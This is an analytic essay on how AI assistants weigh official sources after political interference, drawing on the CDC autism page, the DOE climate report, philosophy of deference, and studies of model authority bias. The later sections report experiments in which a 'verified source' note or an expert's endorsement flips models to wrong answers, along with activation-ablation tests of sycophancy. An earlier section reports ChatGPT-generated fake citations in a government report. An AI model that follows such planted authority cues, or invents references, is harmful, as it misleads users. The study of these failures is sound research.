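The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), an announcement from a co-author's institution, presents the study as evidence that even subtle changes in language can have significant consequences. This seems too strong, because the experiment compared a statement that there is no link with a statement that there may be one and that the authorities have covered it up. The experiment shows that reversing an official message affects readers, but it provides much less evidence about edits like Philip Cooney's, which changed "will" to "may".

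The rise in perceived risk suggests that text gains authority from appearing on an official page, but readers of the new text also trusted the CDC less. An assistant that quotes the page may therefore pass on both the doubt about vaccines and a reason to distrust the CDC's other advice, most of which political appointees have not rewritten. Böhm's participants read the text directly, though, and an assistant's summary could weaken or strengthen either effect.

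### The Energy Department's rival climate report

On 29 July 2025, a month after the assessments went offline, the Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Wright chose the five scientists who wrote it, known as the Climate Working Group. John Christy and Roy Spencer built the first global temperature record from satellites, Judith Curry chaired the earth science school at Georgia Tech, Steven Koonin was the department's under secretary for science from 2009 to 2011, and Ross McKitrick is an environmental economist. Department of Energy (2025) announced the report as "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change". The EPA released the report together with a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare.

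The five-author report accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argues that the warming will probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good. It also concludes that American policy would have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the global climate. The Department of Energy's summary, *Climate*, adds that US historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense. The report gives more space than usual to the benefits of extra carbon dioxide, such as faster plant growth.

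More than 85 climate experts responded within the 30-day comment period. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) runs to over 400 pages and identifies some plain errors. For example, the DOE report includes no statistical analysis to support its claim of "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise. The reviewers point out that the global rate has more than doubled, from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024, and that American tide gauges taken together also show acceleration.

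More often, the reviewers object that a statement in the report is true but incomplete. They agree that the number of hurricanes striking the United States shows no trend, but point out that hurricanes are becoming more intense, strengthening faster, dropping more rain and flooding coasts from a higher sea level. They agree that carbon dioxide on its own can raise crop yields, but expect heat and altered rainfall to outweigh the gain. They also accept that cold kills more Americans than heat does, but argue that the balance will shift as temperatures rise. The report uses the US Corn Belt to show that climate models run too hot, but the region covers less than 1% of the planet, and changes in land use have largely offset the warming there.

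This kind of selection is difficult for an assistant to catch because many of the report's sentences will pass if checked one by one. The problem is what the report leaves out, which the assistant can only notice if it has another assessment for comparison, and the government had just removed the most obvious one.

The reviewers also found that nearly 11% of the report's citations are to its five authors' own work, and more than a quarter are in two of the chapters. The average in the IPCC's most recent volume on physical climate science was 2.4%. The figure shows how narrow the report's base is, but it does not prove bias, because a team of five will naturally cite itself more than a team of hundreds.

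Dessler and Kopp acknowledge that their own review, written in a month, must contain mistakes. A Department of Energy spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the department's own researchers and policy experts had reviewed its report (*Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report ‘Fundamentally Incorrect’*). Curry complained on her blog of "whining and posturing" from climate scientists and professional societies, and saw very little serious, constructive criticism (*DOE Climate Assessment Report*, 2025). That may be a fair description of some of the press statements, but it is hard to apply to a 400-page review that goes through the report claim by claim.

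Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how the department had set up the Climate Working Group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership and work in the open. On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young rejected the administration's position and ruled that the working group "was a Federal Advisory Committee" and was not exempt from the act (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026).

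The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails that the government had to disclose in the case. In April 2025 a political appointee at the Energy Department told the group's five members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. The appointee added in the same email that "the EPA team asked that the document be DOE-branded". Another message mentioned a "rushed" deadline from the EPA. The EPA's proposal later cited the report 22 times.

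The plaintiffs chose which emails to publicise, and other messages might reflect better on the department. But the request about branding shows that the EPA wanted a scientific basis for a decision it was already drafting, and wanted that basis to carry another agency's name. A reader of the proposal, or an assistant summarising it, would see the EPA relying on another agency's apparently separate judgment.

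The court ruled on procedure and did not address whether the report's claims are true, and the report stayed on government websites. The Energy Department's page about it mentions neither the ruling nor the scientists' review. An assistant that retrieved only that page would correctly describe the report as an official publication by five credentialed scientists, but would not tell its user that a court had found the report's production unlawful or that most of the field rejects it.

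### From replacing the assessment to amending it

The Climate Working Group's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, an internal draft disclosed through the litigation, proposed replacing the National Climate Assessment with a "National Global Change Assessment". The director of the research programme would appoint lead authors with the approval of the White House science office. The new report would consider benefits as well as harms and exclude climate scenarios with more than 3°C of warming.

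Comments in the margin show that the group disagreed. Where the draft claims that the assessment neglects subjects other than climate, a commenter identified as "RS" replies that past editions seem to cover most of the subjects listed. RS suggests leading instead with the complaint that the fifth edition mentions its highest emissions scenario more often than all the other scenarios combined.

On 25 August 2026, Wielicki's office and the White House science office proposed turning that complaint into an amendment to the fifth edition. The amendment would add caveats to results based on very high emissions and tell federal agencies not to treat those scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant" (Frazin, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*). The proposal followed a statement by UN scientists earlier that year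 that a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible.

The scenarios are named after their radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, this reaches 8.5 by 2100. Robert Kopp, the Rutgers climate scientist who co-edited the review of the Energy Department's report, agrees that this is not a central estimate. In his formal response, *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), he cites projections with a median of 5.1 and only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. But he notes that the fifth edition already labels the scenario "Very High" and calls a much lower one "Intermediate".

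Kopp objects mainly to the phrase "policy-relevant". Engineers design flood defences for storms they do not expect in any given year, because the damage would be so great. Simulations with very high emissions also let more models reach 4°C of warming within the simulated period, so scientists can study the effects of that temperature whatever path leads to it. 4°C is near the top of one forecast's range for 2100 under current policies and technology, 2.0 to 3.9°C.

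The administration has a reasonable point about emphasis. The working group's draft quotes a passage in the fifth edition about fish dying in overheated lakes. The passage gives only the result for the very high scenario. A hurried reader could take it for a forecast, and an assistant could easily drop the words "under a very high scenario" when shortening it. But an even-handed amendment would also put a caveat on the most optimistic scenarios, and Pacenza and colleagues point out that the proposal has none. Kopp's figures give about a 1% chance of forcing below 2.6, and the assessment's lowest scenario is lower still.

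The process was much less thorough than the original's. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026) reports a group of states' complaints that the public had 15 days to comment on changes to a document of about 2,000 pages, under a word limit and with no promise of a reply. Reviewers of the fifth edition's third draft had 12 weeks. The states also complained that the proposal did not name its authors or reviewers. Kopp recommends that the sixth edition take up the scenario question through the normal procedure.

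In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026), Andrew Dessler, the other editor of the scientists' review, guessed that the administration had given up on writing a whole new assessment. He argued that federal rules on author selection and peer review would make it impossible to lawfully produce the report the administration wants. The comment period closed on 9 September, and no final amendment appears to have followed by the end of November. If one does, AI assistants will face a new difficulty, because it will combine an accurate caveat that few climate scientists would dispute with an instruction that many of them reject.

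### Invented citations in official reports

Officials can also damage an assessment by accident, and AI tools have given them a new way to do it. In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, which Kennedy chairs, published a report on childhood chronic disease, with more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not seem to exist. The report listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as the author of a paper on teenage anxiety that she had not written. The *Washington Post* then found that some of the web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations, a strong sign that someone had used ChatGPT to compile the references. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version.

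Language models produce false references because they generate text that resembles a citation, with a plausible title, a real researcher in the field and a likely journal. An editor can catch the error in a minute by searching for the paper. The commission's review process did not catch these errors, which ought to lower a reader's confidence in the parts of the report that are harder to check. This failure does not show that anyone falsified the references for political reasons.

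States have raised a similar suspicion about the proposed climate amendment, arguing in a September 2026 comment letter that it had the characteristics of a document developed with artificial intelligence. The case is weaker than the one against the MAHA report because the attorneys general are political opponents of the administration and the press release does not list those characteristics. Naming the amendment's authors would have helped to settle the question.

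Such errors can also circulate between models and official documents. A model generates a reference to a nonexistent study, an official report cites it, and a second model retrieves the report and presents the study to a user as one the government relies on. Each step makes the study look better supported. The fake eye disease bixonimania spread through chatbots without official backing. A false reference in a White House report would start with far more credibility, and a correction posted a week later would not change copies people had already downloaded. An assistant can interrupt this process by looking up the cited study, which is one of the few checks on an official document that it can do more easily than a person.

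### Archives, dated snapshots and change logs

Librarians and volunteers have developed several ways of keeping track of official documents. Each supports a different kind of statement by an assistant.

An *archive* keeps the document itself. Dessler and Kopp link to an Internet Archive copy of the fifth assessment's download page from the morning of 30 June 2025, the day the site vanished. It includes the authors' replies to reviewers' comments. With such a copy, an assistant can answer the homeowner in Norfolk from the original text and add that the government has taken the report off its main site. The user then has to trust whoever made the copy. Having two independently captured copies reduces that problem, since a forger would have to alter both. An agency could do better by publishing a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits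 the file. Anyone could then check a private copy against the published hash.

A *dated snapshot* records one page at one moment, and it is most useful when text changes but its web address doesn't. One surviving print of the old autism page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), carries the CDC's own date of 30 December 2024 and a printing time of 4:09 p.m. on 7 August 2025. With this print and a copy from late November, an assistant can report that the CDC's position changed between August and late November and show what changed. More frequent captures narrow the interval. Reporters could place the climate site's removal within a day because there was an archived copy from 29 June.

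Snapshots do not show who made a change or why. In the CDC's case, that information came from officials who talked to reporters and from Kennedy himself. A *change log* is meant to record it before anyone has to ask, listing each edit with its date, reason and approver. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which published the article by Pacenza and colleagues, runs a public tracker of changes to federal environmental websites. It can record what changed and when, but it usually has to leave out the reasons, which only the agency can supply. Böhm argues for clear rules on how agencies review such information before posting it, and the University of Copenhagen's announcement recommends that they document changes openly and test new messages first.

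An official log can be unreliable because the people who interfere may also write the entries. The health department would presumably have logged its edit to the autism page as a "common-sense update". A useful log would therefore need to record details that are harder to misrepresent, such as which scientific office reviewed the new text and which studies prompted it, both of which would have been blank for that page.

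An assistant can report these changes only if it checks a page's history, and ordinary retrieval fetches only the live page. Checking the history of every page would be slow and would mostly turn up corrected typos and new data. A developer could limit the check to pages where the live text conflicts with the model's training data. The autism page would trigger the check, since the old statement would have appeared thousands of times in that data. The assistant could then tell a worried parent that the CDC's page changed in November 2025 on the health secretary's orders, that the agency's specialists were not consulted, and that the large studies behind the earlier wording remain valid.

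## What it means for a model to defer to an official source

An assistant that tells a parent how the CDC's autism page changed still has to answer the parent's question, and its answer depends on how much weight it gives the agency's statement. One way to measure that weight is to suppose the agency changes its statement while all other evidence stays the same. The more the answer changes, the more the assistant defers. Something close to this happened on 19 November 2025, when the CDC reversed its position without any new study. The test works whether or not a language model has beliefs.

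Philosophers have argued about how far a layperson should defer to an expert, and most of their arguments also apply to an AI assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act, as when a legislature sets a speed limit. A health secretary has practical authority over the CDC's staff, who may have to post a sentence because he orders it, but his order gives readers no reason to believe the sentence.

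### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive should pre-empt, or replace, the reasons a person would otherwise act on. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarizes her view that if a person judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons rather than be added to them.

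The main argument for this view concerns track records. Suppose a patient usually accepts a doctor's diagnoses but overrules the ones that seem wrong. The patient makes mistakes as rarely as the doctor when accepting a diagnosis but at their own higher rate when overruling one, so they would do better to accept every diagnosis. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5% of flashes, while rats always pick the more common colour and are right on 75%.

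One kind of reason to defer to an authority applies whatever the authority believes. *Epistemic Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the condition that if the authority "had believed q instead of p, I would have reason to believe q". An assistant that deferred to the CDC for this kind of reason would reverse its answer as soon as the CDC did.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that people who set aside all their own evidence cannot notice when an authority tells them something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she answers that the patient can stop treating the physician as an authority. But the patient can only decide this by weighing the prescription against what they already know, which pre-emption rules out. Lackey adds that following an authority except when its claims are highly doubtful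 would produce a better record than always following it.

Pre-emption also leaves people badly placed if they later lose faith in the authority, because they had no reason to collect other evidence. A model trained only to repeat the CDC would have been in that position on 20 November.

Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, defends a narrower version in *Preemptive Authority*, in which an expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. The patient should ignore their own ideas about pharmacology, but they can still use the fact that no other doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community who knows of no other doctors might rationally follow the prescription. An assistant that could read only one government's documents would be in much the same position.

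Grundmann's version would let an assistant reject the CDC's new text, since most other experts disagree with it. A more basic difficulty in applying pre-emption to an agency is that a track record belongs to the people and methods that earned it. The CDC's specialists earned its reputation on vaccines, but political appointees wrote the new page. Zagzebski conceded a similar point about the Catholic Church to the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who had argued that the people in power in an institution may not be its wisest members.

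### Weighing an authority's word as evidence

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh the testimony with everything else. An adviser also has to be able to explain the advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the test results and is relying only on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, but she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it, so she should not assert it flatly. An assistant that repeats an agency's conclusion without any of the evidence behind it has the same problem.

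This view still permits a lot of deference, because an expert's word can outweigh nearly everything a layperson knows. The main objection is that laypeople weigh evidence badly and count some of it twice. A parent may know of a child who showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination, and may therefore doubt an assessment that found no link between the two. But the researchers knew that such cases occur and designed their studies to find out whether they happen more often than they would by chance. Grundmann argues that when experts have already considered a layperson's evidence, the layperson will usually reach a worse conclusion by adding it again.

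A model can also double-count evidence in the agency's favour, because its training text contains many pages that copied the CDC's old statement, and these can look like separate confirmations.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the weighing view to people who rely on AI systems. He recommends deferring by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withholding or revisiting that deference in any of four circumstances:

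- the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

These conditions also apply to an assistant relying on an agency. The new autism page meets at least the third, because the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies reject it. The conditions matter more for an assistant than for a single reader, since many users will defer to the assistant in turn. Lange warns that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user to a mistake.

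### Choosing between experts who disagree

Both views need some way to decide whom to trust when authorities conflict. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposes five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- *Arguments.* A layperson often can't judge technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not.
- *Agreement.* Other experts may side mostly with one of the two.
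- *Credentials.* Degrees, accreditations and ratings record what other experts think of someone's competence.
- *Interests.* In one study of research on cancer drugs, 38% of the reports that non-profit organisations sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored.
- *Track record.* Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place can see whether it happens.

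Goldman shows that agreement counts only to the extent that the experts are independent. If expert X believes a claim, Y's agreement multiplies the strength of the evidence by the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it were false. If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y copies X only 40% of the time but is equally likely to copy true and false claims. A thousand websites that reprinted the CDC's old text therefore add almost no evidence beyond the text itself.

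Some philosophers doubt that such tests help laypeople much, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem Goldman set. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what people should do when every available expert may be biased, or when they cannot tell which experts are. An assistant has some advantages over a layperson because it can read both sides' arguments and look up their funding in seconds, but it may be equally unable to find out who actually wrote an official sentence.

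### How a small chance of interference weakens a statement

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an independent agency asserts a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false, and otherwise denies it. With probability q, the agency's leaders override the scientists and assert the claim regardless. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the agency asserts the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that it does so if it is false:

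(0.95(1 − q) + q) / (0.05(1 − q) + q)

The first term in each half of the formula covers cases in which the scientists decide, and the second covers the overrides. Multiplying a reader's prior odds by the ratio gives their new odds. The table shows the results for a reader who starts at even odds.

| Chance of an override (q) | Ratio for a statement the leaders want | Reader's belief in that statement | Ratio for a statement the leaders oppose |
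|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 87% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 65% | 19 |

A 10% chance of an override cuts the ratio by almost two-thirds. The scientists rarely assert false claims, so even occasional overrides become the main source of false statements.

The last column stays at 19 because the agency can deny the claim only when the leaders have not intervened. It does so with probability 0.95(1 − q) if the claim is false and 0.05(1 − q) if it is true, so the ratio is 19 whatever the value of q. Denials become rarer as q rises, but each one is as informative as before. If the CDC under Kennedy announced that a vaccine he had criticised was safe, the announcement would deserve more weight than one he had wanted.

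When several agencies under the same leaders assert a claim, their agreement supports it less than it seems to. If q is 0.1 and two agencies with separate leaders both assert the claim, the combined ratio is about 43. If a single override would dictate both statements, the ratio is only about 9. An assistant should therefore be wary of treating five federal websites as five independent sources.

If leaders can silence the agency but cannot write its statements, every statement that appears keeps its ratio of 19, because the scientists wrote it. By this measure, taking the National Climate Assessments offline damaged the value of official climate statements less than rewriting the assessments would have.

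Starting from even odds makes sense when the reader has no other evidence. Someone who has read the autism studies might instead start with a 1% probability that vaccines cause autism. An official statement that they do would raise this to 16% if q were 0, but to just under 2% if q were 0.5, so whether a well-informed parent worries could depend on the choice of q.

### Who could estimate q

Kennedy said he had ordered the change to the autism page, which puts both q and the ratio close to 1. The official wording therefore adds almost nothing to whatever evidence the page cites. Such admissions are rare, so for most pages an estimate of q would have to come from past cases.

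The result depends heavily on which cases one counts. The House subcommittee counted the CDC reports that political appointees altered or delayed in 2020. These were a small share of everything the agency published that year, but the share would be much higher among reports that bore on the administration's handling of the pandemic. A single q for the whole CDC would make an assistant too suspicious of the agency's advice on washing hands and too trusting of its advice on vaccines.

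Career scientists at an agency know most about overrides, but may lose their jobs if they talk. Inspectors general and courts can obtain documents, usually long after users have asked their questions. Outside specialists can judge whether a text fits the evidence, and some have already changed their estimates. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, researchers said they expected more unreliable statements from the CDC. A developer has no inside knowledge of an agency and may have business with the government. An assistant can probably do no better than estimate a rough range for the chance of an override, and raise it when a text on a contested subject changes soon after the agency's leadership does, with no named scientist and no new evidence.

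Users will disagree about q, often along party lines. Suppose two parents start at even odds on whether vaccines cause autism and read both versions of the autism page. For simplicity, treat the new text as a flat denial of the old one and the two statements as independent. One parent trusts the old CDC completely, puts q at 0.5 for the new one, and ends up 91% confident that vaccines do not cause autism. The other trusts the new CDC completely, puts q at 0.5 for the old one, and ends up only 9% confident of that, although both have reasoned correctly from the same two pages.

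An assistant that adopted each parent's q would give them opposite answers and confirm what each already thought. If it used one q for both, it would impose a political judgment that one of them rejects. The assistant can avoid much of this problem by relying on evidence that q does not affect, such as the studies from other countries. Both parents could set the CDC's ratio to 1 and still learn from those studies. This works less well when an agency is nearly the only source, as it is for last week's national count of measles cases.

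### Four rules for answering the autism question

Suppose a parent asked an assistant "Do vaccines cause autism?" on 18 November 2025, the day before the CDC changed its page, and again on 20 November. Four possible rules of deference would have produced these answers:

| Rule | 18 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current official text | No | Possibly, since studies have not ruled it out |
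| Follow the published process | No | No, since nothing shows that the new text went through scientific review |
| Weigh all expert bodies | No | No, although the CDC now disagrees with the others |
| Judge the studies directly | No, since large studies have found no link | The same, since there is no new study |

*Following the current official text* lets anyone check the answer against the page, and the developer doesn't have to judge the science. On 18 November this rule gave parents a good answer, based on a page that cited a 2013 CDC study, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). The rule fails because it treats a politician's edit the same as a scientific correction. It is also hard to apply when a page contradicts itself, as this one did.

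*Following the published process* means using the latest version that went through the agency's stated procedure. This works well for the National Climate Assessment, whose authors and reviewers left a detailed public record. CDC web pages have a much less detailed record, and officials can invoke a procedure without showing that they followed it. Green Matters quotes the new page as beginning "Pursuant to the Data Quality Act", a law that requires agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of their information. The health department also appealed to "gold standard science". An assistant that looked only for such phrases would accept the page. It would need to look for evidence of the review itself, and even that check would fail if officials rewrote the procedure before following it.

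*Weighing all expert bodies* makes it harder for any one government to determine the answer. Within a week of the change, the Autism Science Foundation, Autism Speaks, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network and other groups called the CDC's new claim false in a joint statement (Autism Society, 2025). Some of these groups fund research into the causes of autism, so they had little reason to dismiss a real cause. But they relied on many of the same studies as the medical societies, so their agreement is only partly independent. The rule also depends on who chooses the bodies, since a government could set up a new panel and have it counted. An entire field can also share a bias that no outsider detects.

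*Judging the studies directly* is the only one of the four rules that needs no official or professional body to be trustworthy. A capable model can read far more of the research than a family doctor has time for. But the user can hardly check the result, so relying on it means treating the developer's model as another expert body. The answer depends on which studies the model finds, how it treats poor ones, and what its developer taught it about evidence. A user who pastes in ten carefully selected papers might get a different answer from one who pastes in none.

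The autism question makes the last three rules look better than they are, because the evidence is plentiful, public and mostly old. Suppose instead that the CDC's monitoring of a new vaccine picks up a rare heart problem, and the agency posts a warning the same evening. An assistant following the current text would pass the warning on at once. Under the other rules, it would wait for a review, statements from other bodies or published studies, and some people might be harmed in the meantime.

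A version of Lange's approach handles both cases better than any of the four rules alone. The assistant would follow the current official text by default, but stop deferring to it when it contradicts a large body of public evidence or the view of comparably reliable authorities. It would defer to the heart warning but not to the autism page, which contradicts both. A real discovery that overturns a consensus is harder to handle, because at first it also contradicts nearly everyone. The assistant should then check what the agency has published in support. A new study would justify reopening the question, but the CDC's revised page offered none.

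## How far current models defer to sources labelled official

Researchers usually measure a model's deference by asking the same question while changing who endorses an answer to it. If the endorsed answer is wrong and the model switches to it, the model has given the endorsement more weight than what it learned in training. On trivia and invented facts, most models readily switch to an answer with a label such as "verified source". They switch less often to well-known health falsehoods, even when these are attributed to the World Health Organization (WHO), but there is much less evidence on such claims.

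### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. Each model saw a question once on its own and once with a note that began "According to the verified source" and endorsed the wrong answer. The note offered no argument or evidence. Seven of the eight models switched to the wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of the questions they had got right without the note. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, correctly answered that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn when shown the note.

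The researchers also had a user claim to be "a domain expert" who was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The last two columns of the table compare the two kinds of endorsement on a matched set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Correct answers reversed by the source note | Rise in wrong answers after the source note | Rise in wrong answers after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
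| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The other three models, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo, responded to users nearly as much as to sources. Gemini resisted both, although the researchers could not score almost a quarter of its answers. The scored answers still show that a capable model need not follow such a note.

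Most of the effect came from how authoritative the note sounded. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers to 10% of the questions without a note, about 13% with a hedged suggestion and 67% with the "verified" wording. The endorsement had less effect in a block formatted like a retrieved document, where Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers was 41%, compared with 85% for an inserted note. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 70% and 98%. AI assistants usually receive official pages through retrieval, so the headline figures may overstate the problem for them, though Kumar and Chopra did not test a live search.

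A model can have good reason to reverse its answer. GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of the questions correctly without a note, so the odds that its own answer is right are roughly 12 to 1. Suppose the source has a likelihood ratio of 19, like an agency whose leaders never override its scientists. If that source disagreed, the model's answer would have only a 38% chance of being right, so the model should switch. The prompt did not tell the model how accurate the "verified source" was, so the results show that the label had a large effect on the model's answers, but not how large that effect should have been.

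### Why training against flattery may leave this untouched

Developers have tried to train models out of sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever users assert. If deferring to sources were the same behaviour, this training should reduce it too. Kumar and Chopra tested this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This lets researchers read and alter the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

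The test had three steps:

1. The researchers averaged a model's activations on prompts with a source's wrong endorsement and subtracted the average on prompts without one. The result is a "source direction", roughly the change that the endorsement makes inside the model. They found a "user direction" in the same way.
2. As the model answered, they removed the part of its activations that lay along one direction. If h is the activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are h − (h·v)v.
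3. They counted how often the model still followed wrong endorsements of each kind.

In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. GPT-OSS showed a similar split. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction also cut agreement with users by 37 points, but removing the user direction left agreement with sources unchanged. The researchers drew no conclusion about OLMo-2 because removing a control direction, which represented the model's general assistant persona, affected agreement with sources about as much.

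The source and user directions are almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Models may represent an endorsement in much the same way whoever makes it, with a smaller part of the activations representing the speaker. The original prompts also differed in wording and position, so a second test left the prompt unchanged and shifted activations along the contrast between the two speakers. Shifting the activations for a source's endorsement towards those for a user's endorsement closed 55–61% of the gap in agreement, and the result held for three wordings and two positions.

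Training that targets how models respond to users could therefore leave their response to sources largely unchanged. The results for Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 fit this explanation, since both nearly ignored users but often followed the source note. However, Kumar and Chopra did not train a model against sycophancy and measure its deference to users and sources before and after. They did try a standard method of steering models away from sycophancy. It reduced agreement with wrong sources by 3 to 17 points but agreement with wrong users by less than 3 points, so it is weak evidence of what successful training would do.

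Removing a related "authority direction" worked better in some models. It cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed wrong sources on trivia from 43% to 5%, but GPT-OSS's rate only fell from 60% to 44% and Gemma-4's barely changed. The researchers did not check whether the models could still learn from correct sources afterwards. A model that ignored every source would do very well on this test but could not report last week's national count of measles cases.

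### Government comes first until someone repeats the alternative

The label "verified source" doesn't specify the kind of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared particular kinds, using 13 open-weight models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributed to fictional sources. A prompt might contain one table from the civil registry of an invented town and another from an invented social-media user, each giving a different nationality for the same person. Neither answer was more plausible, and the model could not have learned either in training.

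The researchers calculated a model's preference for the source of answer A as

P(A when the prompt names the sources) − P(A when it does not)

If a model gives the registry's answer a 50% probability without names and 65% with them, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any tendency to favour that answer for other reasons. The researchers also showed the tables in both orders, because models often favour a table for its position.

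Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social-media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The order was much the same when models could choose "Can't be answered". Most models rarely favoured that option, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the question. These agencies had no staff, methods or track record, so the preference came only from the type of name.

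Including the social-media user's table twice in the prompt reversed the ranking. Every model then favoured that version over the government's, and preferences moved by 30 points on average. Two tables from different users had a similar effect, at 34 points, but a single table with both users' names above it shifted preferences by only 6 points. Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than naming additional sources for it. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

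Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source competed with unattributed information, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. The method makes a model's deference more consistent, whether or not the source deserves it. The researchers acknowledge that institutions can be captured, and the method would preserve a preference for a captured one.

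Models can handle repetition better when a prompt explains where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found that repeating one report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed them by 6 points, and adding one with a separate observation changed them by 59. This pattern is close to Goldman's rule that agreement counts only when it is independent. Search results seldom come with such an explanation, so an assistant would have to work out which pages had copied one another.

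### Expertise and subject

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 fairly small models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question came with a line such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B". Endorsements from people with more expertise generally influenced the models' answers more, whether the endorsements were right or wrong.

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own, 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer, and 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by only 2 points.

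These figures also show why developers might want some deference. The model gains 38 points when the physician is right and loses 36 when the physician is wrong, so following physicians improves its score if they are right more than about 48% of the time. Most physicians would easily exceed that on exam questions. The study is weaker evidence about models that reason at length, because the researchers measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the models write out any reasoning.

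Other signs of authority had less effect. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims and found that a journal's prestige made almost no difference. In Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a fabricated citation on a false claim reduced errors, perhaps because it made the models more suspicious. But the same models' error rates rose by 15 to 22 points when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Such suspicion would be a problem for official assessments, most of which are accurate.

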